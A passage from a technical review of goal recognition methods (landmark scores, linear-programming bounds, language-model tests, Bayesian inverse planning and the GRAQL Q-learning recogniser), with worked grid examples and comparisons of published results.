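Both scores choose RED, the true goal, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to BED, since both towers need E on D. RED is ahead because R is already clear on the table while D covers B, and the scores count facts that were true before the agent moved. SAD also outscores BED, which is more troubling because putting E on D is a detour for anyone building SAD. A plan-cost recogniser would give a more sensible answer here, tying RED with BED and putting SAD last. The shortest plans for RED and BED take six actions each and include both observed actions, whereas SAD takes eight actions, or ten if the agent first puts E on D.

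With a complete and accurate record, the true goal always gets the highest possible score, because the agent has achieved all of that goal's landmarks. Other goals may tie with it. This guarantee doesn't cover cases where one candidate goal is part of another, since an agent on its way to the larger goal may complete the smaller one first.

With shorter records, a recogniser can also return every goal whose score is within a chosen threshold of the best. In the example, a threshold of 20 percentage points would return all three words with either score.

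### Fast recognition, except on open ground

The recogniser extracts landmarks once for each candidate goal. It then compares each new observation with the stored lists, without searching for a plan. Adding a candidate goal requires one more extraction.

This speed is of little use when there are few landmarks to count. On the open grid, the grocery at (3,3) has only two conjunctive landmarks, being at home and being at the grocery, because the walker can bypass any single cell in between. The workplace also has two. After the moves east, east and north, the walker has reached one of each goal's two landmarks, so both goals score 0.5, and they stay tied until the walker arrives at one of them. After the same three moves, Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with the settings used earlier, gives the grocery a probability of 0.81.

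The walker must enter the grocery's cell from one of its neighbours. This is a disjunctive landmark, and Pereira and colleagues use only conjunctive ones. A wall with a single gap would help, because the gap would be a landmark for every goal behind the wall. The park walker's habit cannot count as a landmark, because there are other routes to the grocery.

The same weakness appears in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a walled grid, where each goal has few landmarks. With 30% of the actions visible and no threshold, the goal-completion score identified the true goal in 57% of Sokoban problems, compared with 96% in a lift domain where every passenger has to board before getting out.

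### Results against plan-cost recognisers

Pereira and colleagues tested their scores on thousands of problems from 15 planning domains. One of the methods they compared against was the fast version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, which estimates plan costs without searching for a plan. The table shows the share of problems in which the true goal was among those returned and, in brackets, the average number of goals returned.

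| Domain (average candidates) | Actions visible | Goal completion, no threshold | Goal completion, 20% threshold | Estimated plan costs (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World (20) | 10% | 39.9% (1.1) | 86.4% (8.9) | 86.8% (7.8) |
| Blocks World (20) | 50% | 65.1% (1.1) | 98.7% (6.1) | 97.9% (2.6) |
| Logistics (10.5) | 10% | 55.5% (1.7) | 94.7% (4.2) | 99.3% (3.0) |
| Logistics (10.5) | 50% | 90.1% (1.1) | 100% (2.1) | 98.6% (1.3) |
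| Dock-worker robots (7.25) | 10% | 36.9% (1.1) | 94.1% (5.8) | 83.3% (4.2) |
| Dock-worker robots (7.25) | 50% | 66.6% (1.0) | 100% (3.9) | 72.6% (2.3) |
| Sokoban (7.25) | 10% | 53.5% (2.1) | 88.1% (3.8) | 69.1% (4.0) |
| Sokoban (7.25) | 50% | 71.4% (1.3) | 94.1% (2.0) | 89.2% (4.2) |

Without a threshold, the landmark score nearly always returns a single goal, which is often wrong when the record is short. A 20% threshold recovers most of the missed goals but returns many more candidates. In Blocks World and Logistics, estimated plan costs find the true goal about as often with a shorter list. Landmarks do better in Sokoban, even though it has few of them. They also do better in the dock-worker domain, where plans average 52 actions. There, the cost estimate got worse as more of the plan became visible, falling to 67.8% with every action visible, while the landmark score reached 100%.

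The difference in speed is much clearer. Computing the landmark scores took less than 0.7 seconds per problem, including extracting the landmarks, while the 2009 estimate took up to 25 seconds. The 2010 method, which runs a planner, averaged more than 1,000 seconds in several domains and was up to about 2,900 times slower than the landmark scores.

The 2010 method also had low accuracy in these tests, probably in large part because of the 20-minute limit. In a domain about ferrying cars, it found the true goal in only half the problems, even with the complete plan visible. Pereira and colleagues then filtered the goals, discarding those well behind on landmarks before calling the planner. With the filter, average time fell from 1,015 to 46 seconds and the method found the true goal every time. But in Blocks World with 10% of the actions visible, the filter sometimes discarded the true goal,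 cutting the 2009 method's success from 86.8% to 60.9%.

When Pereira and colleagues added two random actions as false observations to half-visible records in the key-fetching grid, goal completion found the true goal in 85.5% of problems and the 2010 method in 3.3%. A landmark recogniser can skip an action that matches no landmark, whereas the plan-cost method has to fit every observation into a plan. But in the hacking domain, the 2009 estimate did better than goal completion, at 95.5% to 83.3%.

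### Counting actions with a linear program

Landmark scores leave out most of what a domain model implies about plan cost. In *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Santos, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2021) recover much of this information without running a planner. Their method considers only how many times a plan uses each action, not the order of the actions.

Each possible action gets a variable for its count, and the counts of any real plan must satisfy certain linear constraints. Some constraints come from landmarks. If the walker must visit the grocery and only two moves lead into it, the counts of those moves must add up to at least 1. Other constraints come from the balance of facts. The walker has to enter each cell as often as they leave it, except for the start and the destination. A solver then finds the lowest total cost that satisfies all the constraints. It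 works quickly because the method allows fractional counts, so the problem is a linear program and can be solved in polynomial time.

The result, h(G), is a lower bound on the cost of reaching G, because the cheapest real plan also satisfies the constraints. A second linear program requires the counts to cover the observed actions as well, which gives a second lower bound, h_O(G). The recogniser returns the goals with the smallest difference:

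h_O(G) − h(G)

This measures a detour as before, but with two quick estimates instead of two plans. After the moves east, east, north on the grid, the difference is 6 − 6 = 0 for the grocery and 8 − 6 = 2 for the workplace, so the linear program separates two goals that landmark counting leaves tied.

But the linear program's counts need not form an executable plan. Suppose the only observation is a move from four cells west of home to five cells west. A walker going to the grocery would need ten extra moves to go there and back. The linear program can cover the observation with a two-move loop that is disconnected from the rest of the route, so it adds only two moves.

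Santos and colleagues also handle false observations. The user supplies the sensor's expected error rate, and the program may leave that share of the observations unexplained. In their example, two goals are each three moves from the start, and the last of eight observations is false. With all eight included, the lower bounds are 13 for the true goal and 11 for the other, so the recogniser chooses the wrong goal. An error rate of 20% lets the program drop one observation, which changes the bounds to 7 and 9, and the recogniser then chooses the true goal.

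A further adjustment lets the recogniser accept more goals when much of the plan seems to be missing. If h_O(G) is well above the number of observations, the agent must have taken steps that the observer didn't see. The recogniser turns this gap into a ratio between 1 and 2, and accepts any goal whose cost difference is at most that ratio times the smallest difference. In the same example with only one observation, the differences are 4 and 6 and the ratio is about 1.86. The limit is then 7.4, so the recogniser keeps both goals. But the adjustment has no effect when the smallest difference is 0, because the limit is then also 0. This can easily happen when the agent is efficient and the record is short.

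To test the method, Santos and colleagues built 8,288 problems from 12 domains, with optimal and suboptimal plans and with and without false observations. They also calculated which candidate goals a perfect recogniser should return. When 10% of an optimal Blocks World plan was visible, an average of eight out of about 20 candidates had an optimal plan that contained the observations. The observations in such a case therefore don't justify returning only one goal, even if that goal is correct.

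Their agreement ratio measures this by dividing the number of goals that appear in both the recogniser's answer and the correct set by the number that appear in either. Santos and colleagues report that, with a limit of five seconds per problem, their method generally improved on earlier ones in agreement, in spread and in how often it found the true goal. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues later added new constraints in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) and proved that these still give lower bounds on the cost of plans that fit the observations.

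### Language models with the same domain model

A language model can also read a written domain model. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues gave four language models the same PDDL descriptions that the landmark recogniser uses, along with the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. Each model had to assign the goals scores that summed to 1, return those tied for the highest score, and explain its answer. The models received no worked examples or extra training.

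The problems came from four domains. Blocks World has about 20 candidate goals and plans of around 15 actions. Campus, which covers a student's activities, has two candidates and plans of five or six actions. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, has seven candidates and plans of about 22 actions. The dock-worker domain also has about seven candidates, but its plans average 52 actions. Gusmão and colleagues gave the recognisers 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the actions, with 429 problems at each partial level and 163 at full observability.

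| Recogniser | True goal returned: 10% visible | 50% | 100% | Precision: 10% visible | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 54.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 32.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 23.9% |

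Much of GPT-OSS's early lead comes from its longer lists of tied goals, which average 4.9 goals against 1.3 for landmarks. Random lists of the same lengths in each domain would include the true goal about 40% of the time for GPT-OSS and 12% for landmarks. Landmarks had higher precision at every level of partial observation. GPT-OSS overtook them only when the whole plan was visible, with 94.2% against 89.1%.

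GPT-4o made little use of extra evidence. It returned the true goal in every Campus problem, but at 10% observability it returned an average of 1.9 of the two candidates. In the dock-worker domain it was right 25% of the time with the full plan visible, about what it would get by guessing the same number of goals. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list.

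The models may have done worse because the prompt didn't mention that actions could be missing from the record. GPT-OSS once identified an observed action as impossible without some earlier step, so it scored all the goals equally. Qwen 3.5 sometimes labelled the sequence impossible and gave no answer. But missing actions can't explain the errors at full observability, where GPT-5.4 got the final tower wrong in one problem despite being given every action.

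The landmark recogniser was also faster, averaging 1.7 to 4.5 seconds across the domains and observability levels, compared with about 7 to 18 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 26 to 201 for GPT-OSS on a local graphics card. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, but developers have since released considerably stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to what the best language models can now do. Gusmão and colleagues also left open whether their models would have done better by reasoning through the evidence before giving their scores.

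## Inverse planning for agents that plan imperfectly

Critics often object that planner-based recognisers rely on agents behaving optimally, while people take wrong turns, forget their keys and change their minds. Inverse planning addresses this by explicitly modelling how an imperfect agent plans, then using Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed actions. Like the plan-cost and landmark methods, it needs a model of the environment.

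### Random errors in each action

The usual model of an imperfect agent is the Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π_G(a | s) = exp(β Q_G(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_G(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ in state s. Q_G(s, a) is the value of action a for goal G, here minus the total cost of taking a and then following the cheapest route to G. With β = 0 the agent acts at random, and with a very large β it chooses evenly among the best actions. Ramírez and Geffner apply a similar exponential to the cost of whole plans, whereas the Boltzmann policy applies it to one action at a time.

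On the grid, the walker who has moved east twice is at (2,0). For a shopper, going north or east from there leads to the grocery in four moves, while going south or west leads there in six. For a commuter, north is one of the six-move options. A move north is therefore exp(2β) times as likely for a shopper as for a commuter:

| β | P(north given grocery) | P(north given workplace) | Posterior for grocery after two moves east | Posterior for grocery after the move north |
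|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.998 |

The two goals stay tied after two moves east, whatever the value of β. Flipping the grid north to south swaps the two destinations but leaves a move east unchanged, so that move is equally likely under both goals. This model also cannot capture the park walker's habit, because north and east have the same value for someone leaving home for the grocery.

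The policy partly accounts for how many good options an agent has. A walker going to a third candidate, the bakery at (3,0), has only one good move at each step, while a walker going to the grocery or the workplace has two. After two moves east, the bakery's posterior is 0.57 with β = 1, compared with 0.47 from Ramírez and Geffner's formula.

### How people infer goals in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed volunteers animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched the alien stop partway and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier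 point. In the third, 23 people watched complete routes to a single goal and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with four models. The first had a single fixed goal and a Boltzmann policy. The second allowed the goal to change after any step, and the third allowed a stop on the way. The fourth was a simple rule that used only the latest move. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements. They fitted the models' settings on resampled data to limit overfitting.

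| Model | Judging during the path | Judging an earlier point | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst because it could explain a detour only as noise. It fitted the first experiment best with β = 0.5, compared with β = 2 for the changing-goal model, so it treated as random error much of the behaviour that the changing-goal model treated as purposeful. In the third experiment, people inferred a deliberate stop when the alien repeatedly made a large detour through the same place from different starting points. They did not infer one when the detour was small or an obstacle could explain it.

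The latest-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. The two differed mainly when the recent moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. For example, when the alien walked around a wall instead of through its gap, people rated the goal that justified the longer route nearly twice as likely as the other. Under the rule, the two goals were about equally likely.

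These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the results don't show how well any of the models would recognise the goals of real people. Masters and Vered noted in 2021 that research on changing goals, which Baker and colleagues had begun in 2005, did not seem to have caught on.

### A planner with a limited search budget

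A Boltzmann policy requires the value of each action for every candidate goal, which is easy to compute in a small maze but impractical in a domain with 10³⁰ states. It also treats each wrong step as a separate random error, which is a strange way to describe someone who walks the wrong way for ten steps and then turns back. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

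SIPS assumes that the agent plans only a little way ahead, so it can follow a sensible-looking plan into a dead end. The modelled agent first draws a random search budget, the number of states it will examine before acting, which averaged 38 in the main tests. It then runs a randomised version of A*, a standard search algorithm that ranks states by the cost of reaching them plus an estimate of the remaining cost. The randomised version picks the next state by chance, favouring those with a low total. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it selected. It plans again when it gets there, or sooner if something unexpected happens.

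The recogniser tracks the agent with a particle filter, a set of weighted guesses that it updates after each observation. Each guess, or particle, combines a goal with a partial plan.

1. The recogniser creates several particles for each candidate goal (ten in the main tests), with no plans yet.
2. At each new time step, it extends any plan that has run out by running the budgeted search. The other particles need no planning.
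3. Each particle's plan predicts the agent's next state. The recogniser multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual observation given that state, allowing for small sensor errors.
4. The total weight of a goal's particles, divided by the weight of all particles, is the goal's posterior probability.
5. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, the recogniser copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. An optional step then proposes goals near the agent's current state, or new plans from the point where an old plan went wrong.

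On the grid, a particle with the workplace as its goal and the plan "east, east, south" loses almost all its weight if the walker goes north on the third step. A particle with the same goal but only the plan "east, east" has to plan again at that step, and a poor search might still produce a move north.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two other methods. One calculated a Boltzmann policy for each goal, using up to 250,000 updates to randomly sampled states. The other, adapted from Ramírez and Geffner, found an optimal plan from the current state to every goal at every step. These are the results on suboptimal behaviour, with half of each trajectory visible:

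| Domain (candidates) | SIPS: true goal top-ranked | SIPS: time per step | Boltzmann policies: true goal top-ranked | Boltzmann policies: time per step | Plan costs: true goal top-ranked | Plan costs: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 50% | 2.3 s | 42% | 0.2 s | 100% | 7.7 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 75% | 0.9 s | 33% | 133 s | 70% | 3.1 s |
| Block words (5) | 90% | 4.4 s | 47% | 61 s | 100% | 39 s |
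| Hacking (20) | 80% | 27 s | 5% | 1,040 s | 100% | 330 s |

SIPS is clearly faster than the plan-cost method but less accurate in three of the four domains, even though the test trajectories came from SIPS's own model of the agent, with the same settings. The plan-cost method's perfect score in the taxi domain probably includes ties, since it gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.35 with three candidate goals. That average was higher in block words (0.77) and hacking (0.99).

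The Boltzmann policies did badly largely because the calculation had not converged. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focused the calculation on the states in the test trajectories, which a real recogniser couldn't know in advance, the true goal ranked first in every hacking problem at the halfway point.

SIPS was also tested on plans made by five volunteers. Given the first three-quarters of each plan, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of the door-and-key problems and 73% of the block problems. The volunteers' plans are better evidence about human planning than the simulated trajectories, though five people is a very small sample.

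### Recognising a goal after the plan has failed

SIPS has a clearer advantage when the agent makes a mistake it can't undo. In the door-and-key domain, each key opens one door. In one example, an agent heading for a blue gem behind two doors ignores two nearby keys and uses its only key on the first door, so it can no longer reach the gem.

SIPS favours the blue gem as soon as the agent turns towards the first door, and keeps favouring it after the failure. It models an agent that plans with a rough distance estimate that ignores doors, so walking towards the gem without enough keys is a plausible mistake. The plan-cost method requires a plan from the current state to the goal. After the failure it gives all three gems equal probability, and in a second example it wrongly switches to the only gem still within reach. The Boltzmann method also settles on the wrong gem, a red one.

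Zhi-Xuan and colleagues collected human judgements on ten trajectories, six of them with marked detours or failures. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method. This was a pilot study with only five or eight people (the paper gives both numbers). The researchers chose the failure examples as illustrations and report no accuracy rate for failed plans in general.

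Later work also assumes limited planning but models it differently. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed partial plan with a Boltzmann policy that the modelled agent improves with a little more search at each step. It also removes the fixed list of goals, so when an agent stacks the letter I on N, for instance, the recogniser can propose "pink" as a possible word. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also uses a Boltzmann policy, based on estimated plan costs, and infers what the agent believes as well as what it wants.

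*AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model by proposing a set of mental variables, such as beliefs and goals, and then adjusting the set to the problem. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent act on a set of blocks and judged which of two arrangements it intended to build, or inferred its actions. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88. Like Baker and colleagues' results, this is evidence about how people infer goals, but it does not show how often they are right.

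### Less confidence in erratic agents

Another way to handle imperfect behaviour is to lower the recogniser's confidence. Masters and Sardina consider a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, and who heats the oven. Heating the oven helps with none of these meals, so an observer can call it irrational without knowing the cook's goal.

Existing formulas handle such behaviour badly. Suppose the walker reaches (2,1) and then goes once around a block, wasting four moves whatever the destination. With β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula raises the grocery's probability from 0.81 to 0.88. Masters and Sardina prove that the formula raises the probability of its leading goal whenever the wasted effort is the same for every goal. Goal mirroring divides the ideal cost by the cost of the plan through the observations, so with enough wasted effort it favours whichever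 goal had the highest ideal cost from the start.

Their remedy begins with a measure of rationality:

R = the largest value, over all goals, of c(G) / c(G, O)

R is 1 if the record fits a cheapest plan for at least one goal, and it falls as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. The recogniser then uses R to set β:

P(G | O) ∝ exp(−R^k Δ(G, O))

Here Δ is Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference, and k is a positive constant that controls how quickly confidence falls. With k = 2 and equal priors, the grocery has a probability of 0.88 when the walker first reaches (2,1). After one loop around the block, R is 6/10 and the probability drops to 0.67. After a second loop, the probability is 0.59.

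This change can stop a system from acting too soon, but it never alters the ranking of the goals, so it can't correct a wrong first choice. Masters and Sardina support the change with proofs and three constructed paths, but do not test it on recorded behaviour. On a zigzag path, the original formula gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and later gave another more than 0.99, while the new formula gave them 0.63 and 0.60.

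It is also doubtful that inefficient behaviour should always reduce confidence. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* cites experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often recognised goals quickly from motions that were far from optimal, and more slowly from optimal ones. For example, someone who takes a wide turn towards the grocery wastes effort but makes the destination obvious.

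### Habits are not random errors

Both the Boltzmann policy and Masters and Sardina's formula allow for degrees of departure from the optimal plan. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to the assumption that people are noisy but unbiased. They argue that models of people should account for how behaviour differs between individuals, depends on the situation and changes over time. Their paper concerns people who give feedback to reinforcement learning systems and reports no experiments, but the objection applies equally to goal recognition.

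Random errors tend to cancel out as the record grows, but habits don't. Suppose a commuter always goes east, east and north to buy coffee before turning south to work. With β = 1 and equal priors, a fixed-goal Boltzmann recogniser gives the grocery a probability of 0.88 at the coffee shop every morning. Lowering β would reduce that probability, but the recogniser would still favour the wrong destination. The park walker is a harder case for Masters and Sardina's measure, because the habit adds no path cost and R stays at 1.

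*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a Boltzmann policy but notes that the policy covers only non-systematic departures from the optimum. Inverse planning is not limited to this policy, and a modeller who knows of a systematic pattern can write it into the model. For example, the modeller can add the coffee shop as a possible stop, as in Baker and colleagues' third model. For the park walker, suppose the modeller knows that one in ten grocery trips starts with a move east, compared with half of trips to work. With equal priors, a first move east then gives the workplace a probability of 0.83.

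Sometimes the modeller knows the kind of bias but not its strength. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents whose memory fades. The modeller specifies the form of the decay, and a particle filter infers its rate from the agent's behaviour while tracking what the agent may remember. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds costs that depend on the relationship between two people, and uses a language model to supply parts of the model that vary with the situation.

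*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) requires less advance knowledge. It assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions, so an agent's early departures from optimal behaviour can help predict later ones. This lets the model adapt to a person over a short episode. The experiments involved predicting and collaborating with people whose reward was known, and did not test inferring unknown goals.

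All these methods depend on someone choosing a suitable family of models. When nobody can describe the pattern in advance, a recogniser can instead learn it from recorded behaviour, either by inferring the agent's costs from past routes or by imitating the routes directly, as Elhadad and colleagues do in their tests on biased behaviour.

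## One table of action values per goal: GRAQL

The recognisers described so far all need a written model of the environment. Amado and colleagues' 2022 framework instead trains one reinforcement learner per candidate goal before the observed agent appears, then compares the observed steps with what each learner has learned. They tested a version called GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning), which stores each learner's action values in a table.

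### Filling the tables

Each candidate goal gets its own table, with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. The learner receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. After each action it adjusts one entry using the standard Q-learning rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the entry. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less. The learner starts with random actions, then increasingly takes the action with the highest value, until only 1% of its choices are random.

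The first success changes only the entry for the last move before the goal. The next time the learner passes through, the entry for the preceding move changes too, so values spread backwards from the goal. With enough practice on the grid, each entry settles at 100 × 0.9^d, where d is the number of moves still needed after the action. Moving east from home leaves the walker five moves from either destination, so the entry for that move is 59.0 in both tables.

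### Three ways to score a record

The simplest score, MaxUtil, looks up each observed step in a goal's table and adds the values. The goal with the highest total wins:

MaxUtil(G, O) = Σ Q_G(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The other two scores first turn the table into a policy, dividing each value by the sum of the values in the same state:

π_G(a | s) = Q_G(s, a) / Σ Q_G(s, a′)

If a table contains negative values, GRAQL first raises all its values by the same amount.

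The second score adapts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares π_G with a pseudo-policy π_O, which gives probability 1 to each action the agent took. The goal with the lowest score wins:

KL(G, O) = Σ π_G(aᵢ | sᵢ) log [π_G(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_O(aᵢ | sᵢ)]

Since π_O is 1 at every observed step, this reduces to a sum of π log π. Each term is lowest when π is about 0.37 and rises to 0 as π approaches either 0 or 1. Taken literally, the formula gives the same score to an action that a shopper would certainly take and one that a shopper would never take. Reversing the order of the two distributions would give a sum of −log π instead, which would rank the goals by their likelihoods, as in Bayes' rule.

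The third score, Divergence Point, finds the first observed action that has a probability of 0.1 or less under a goal's policy:

DP(G, O) = −min{t : π_G(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) ≤ 0.1}

A later divergence means a better fit, and the minus sign turns this into a distance, so the lowest value wins.

### Why the margins are thin

With fully learned tables, the walker's three moves have these values and probabilities:

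| Observed move | Value for grocery | Value for workplace | Probability given grocery | Probability given workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East from (0,0) | 59.0 | 59.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| East from (1,0) | 65.6 | 65.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| North from (2,0) | 72.9 | 59.0 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MaxUtil total | 197.6 | 183.7 | | |

The two moves east score the same for both goals, and the move north scores higher for the grocery. But a commuter who goes north can still turn round and get to work only two moves later than necessary. That delay reduces the value of the move to 0.9², or 81%, of the best move's value. On an open grid, no single wrong move can lower the value by more than this 19%. MaxUtil then adds the values of the neutral moves to both totals, which shrinks the grocery's lead to 7%.

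The KL-based score also ranks the grocery first, by −1.07 to −1.05. Divergence Point leaves the goals tied, because no move on this grid has a probability below 0.22 once the tables are complete. It would have the opposite problem in a domain with a dozen equally good actions, since each would have a probability below 0.1.

The probabilities are so similar because dividing the values by their sum gives a Boltzmann policy with β = 0.105, under which an agent moves almost at random. Amado and colleagues call this a softmax policy, but a true softmax would raise e to the power of each value before dividing. The move north would then be about a million times as likely for a shopper as for a commuter, instead of 1.23 times. Both figures come from the same tables, so neither reliably measures confidence.

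A discount factor closer to 1 makes the margins even thinner. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) used 0.99 for GRAQL on a grid, so a two-step delay lowers an action's value by 2% instead of 19%.

Small margins make MaxUtil sensitive to uneven training. If every value in the grocery's table were 10% too low, its total would fall to 177.8 and the workplace would win. The other two scores would not change, because dividing by the sum cancels any shortfall that lowers all the values in a state by the same percentage.

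### Tests without noise

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL in three domains: Blocks, Hanoi (moving discs between pegs) and SkGrid (navigation on a grid). Each domain had ten problems, each with four candidate goals that the researchers chose to be close together. Every problem came in seven variants, five showing between 10 and 100% of an optimal plan and two with added detours, for a total of 210 recognition problems. The learners trained for 500 episodes, or attempts to reach the goal, per goal.

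The table gives average F-scores for the five variants without detours, with precision and recall in brackets. It compares GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 plan-cost recogniser.

| Recogniser | Blocks | Hanoi | SkGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAQL, KL-based | 0.94 (0.94, 0.94) | 0.90 (0.90, 0.90) | 0.88 (0.88, 0.88) |
| GRAQL, MaxUtil | 0.97 (0.96, 0.98) | 0.91 (0.83, 1.00) | 0.70 (0.70, 0.70) |
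| GRAQL, Divergence Point | 0.93 (0.88, 1.00) | 0.87 (0.77, 1.00) | 0.61 (0.45, 0.96) |
| Plan costs | 0.67 (0.56, 0.92) | 0.56 (0.40, 1.00) | 0.75 (0.62, 0.98) |

Only the KL-based score beat the plan-cost recogniser in all three domains. Its lead was largest on short records. With 10% of the plan visible in Blocks, it had an F-score of 0.80, compared with 0.39 for the plan-cost recogniser.

The plan-cost recogniser had higher recall than the KL-based score in Hanoi and SkGrid because it returns every tied goal. The KL-based score nearly always returns only one goal, since learned values are rarely exactly equal. In Hanoi, the plan-cost recogniser returned an average of 3.5 goals with 10% of the plan visible and 2.1 with the whole plan visible. The true goal was always among them, but most of the goals it returned were wrong.

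GRAQL's tables must have separated goals that plan costs left tied, because breaking ties at random wouldn't explain its higher F-scores. When two goals are tied, returning both gives an F-score of 0.67, while picking one at random gives 0.50 on average. GRAQL may have separated the goals partly because it had more information. It received each observed action with the state in which the agent took it, while the plan-cost recogniser used only the actions. A tenth of an eight-step plan is about one observation, but in Blocks a single state shows where every block is.

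Amado and colleagues explored this with two variants of MaxUtil. When only the states are visible, it assumes that the agent took the best action in each:

MaxUtil(G, states) = Σ max over a of Q_G(sᵢ, a)

On the grid, this variant cannot separate the destinations until it sees the walker at (2,1), since all the earlier positions are equally far from both. When only the actions are visible, MaxUtil considers every state in which the observed action would be a best choice and takes the highest value among them:

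MaxUtil(G, actions) = Σ max over s of Q_G(s, aᵢ), where aᵢ is a best action in s

This is extremely optimistic in navigation. A move east could be the last step before the grocery or the last step before the workplace, so it earns 100 for both. A move north also earns 100 for both if the grid continues south of the workplace. In SkGrid the action-only variant had a precision of 0.23, about the same as guessing randomly among four goals. But in Blocks and Hanoi both variants beat the plan-cost recogniser on every measure except recall, so the extra information can't be the whole explanation there.

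The published figures also contain a discrepancy. Ten problems with four candidate goals each give 40 decisions to accept or reject a goal. In Blocks with 10% visible, the plan-cost recogniser's recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.25 correspond to 9 correct answers, 27 wrong ones and one missed goal, or 28 errors. Over 40 decisions, that would give an accuracy of 0.30, but the reported accuracy is 0.44, which matches 50 decisions. The recogniser's other accuracies also fit 50 decisions, while GRAQL's fit 40. The plan-cost recogniser therefore seems to have had five candidates per problem, and a fifth candidate can only add wrong answers. The effect is probably modest. If a quarter of its wrong answers came from the extra goal, removing them would raise its average F-score in SkGrid to about 0.80, still below the KL-based score's 0.88.

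### Does GRAQL handle noise better?

Amado and colleagues also report "superior performance in noisy environments". Their noise consists of real detours that add four actions to each plan. The table lists the F-scores on clean records first, then on records with these detours.

| Domain | Actions visible | KL-based | MaxUtil | Divergence Point | Plan costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 50% | 1.00 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
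| Blocks | 100% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Hanoi | 50% | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.59 → 0.56 |
| Hanoi | 100% | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| SkGrid | 50% | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| SkGrid | 100% | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 0.78 → 0.78 |

The claim holds in Hanoi, where all three GRAQL scores averaged at least 0.85 on the noisy records, compared with 0.61 for plan costs. In Blocks, where plan costs averaged 0.81, it holds for MaxUtil (0.95) and Divergence Point (0.89) but not for the KL-based score (0.67). In SkGrid, plan costs had the best average at 0.77, followed by the KL-based score at 0.70, MaxUtil at 0.60 and Divergence Point at 0.51. The KL-based score led there when the whole noisy record was visible. Each cell in the table covers only ten problems, so small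 differences mean little.

Amado and colleagues conclude that plan costs and the KL-based score are more sensitive to noise than the other two. The comparison at equal observability suggests otherwise for plan costs, whose F-score never fell by more than 0.03. This kind of noise should have little effect on them, because a detour that the agent reverses usually adds the same cost to the plans for every goal and so leaves the ranking unchanged. GRAQL already had its advantage in Hanoi on clean records.

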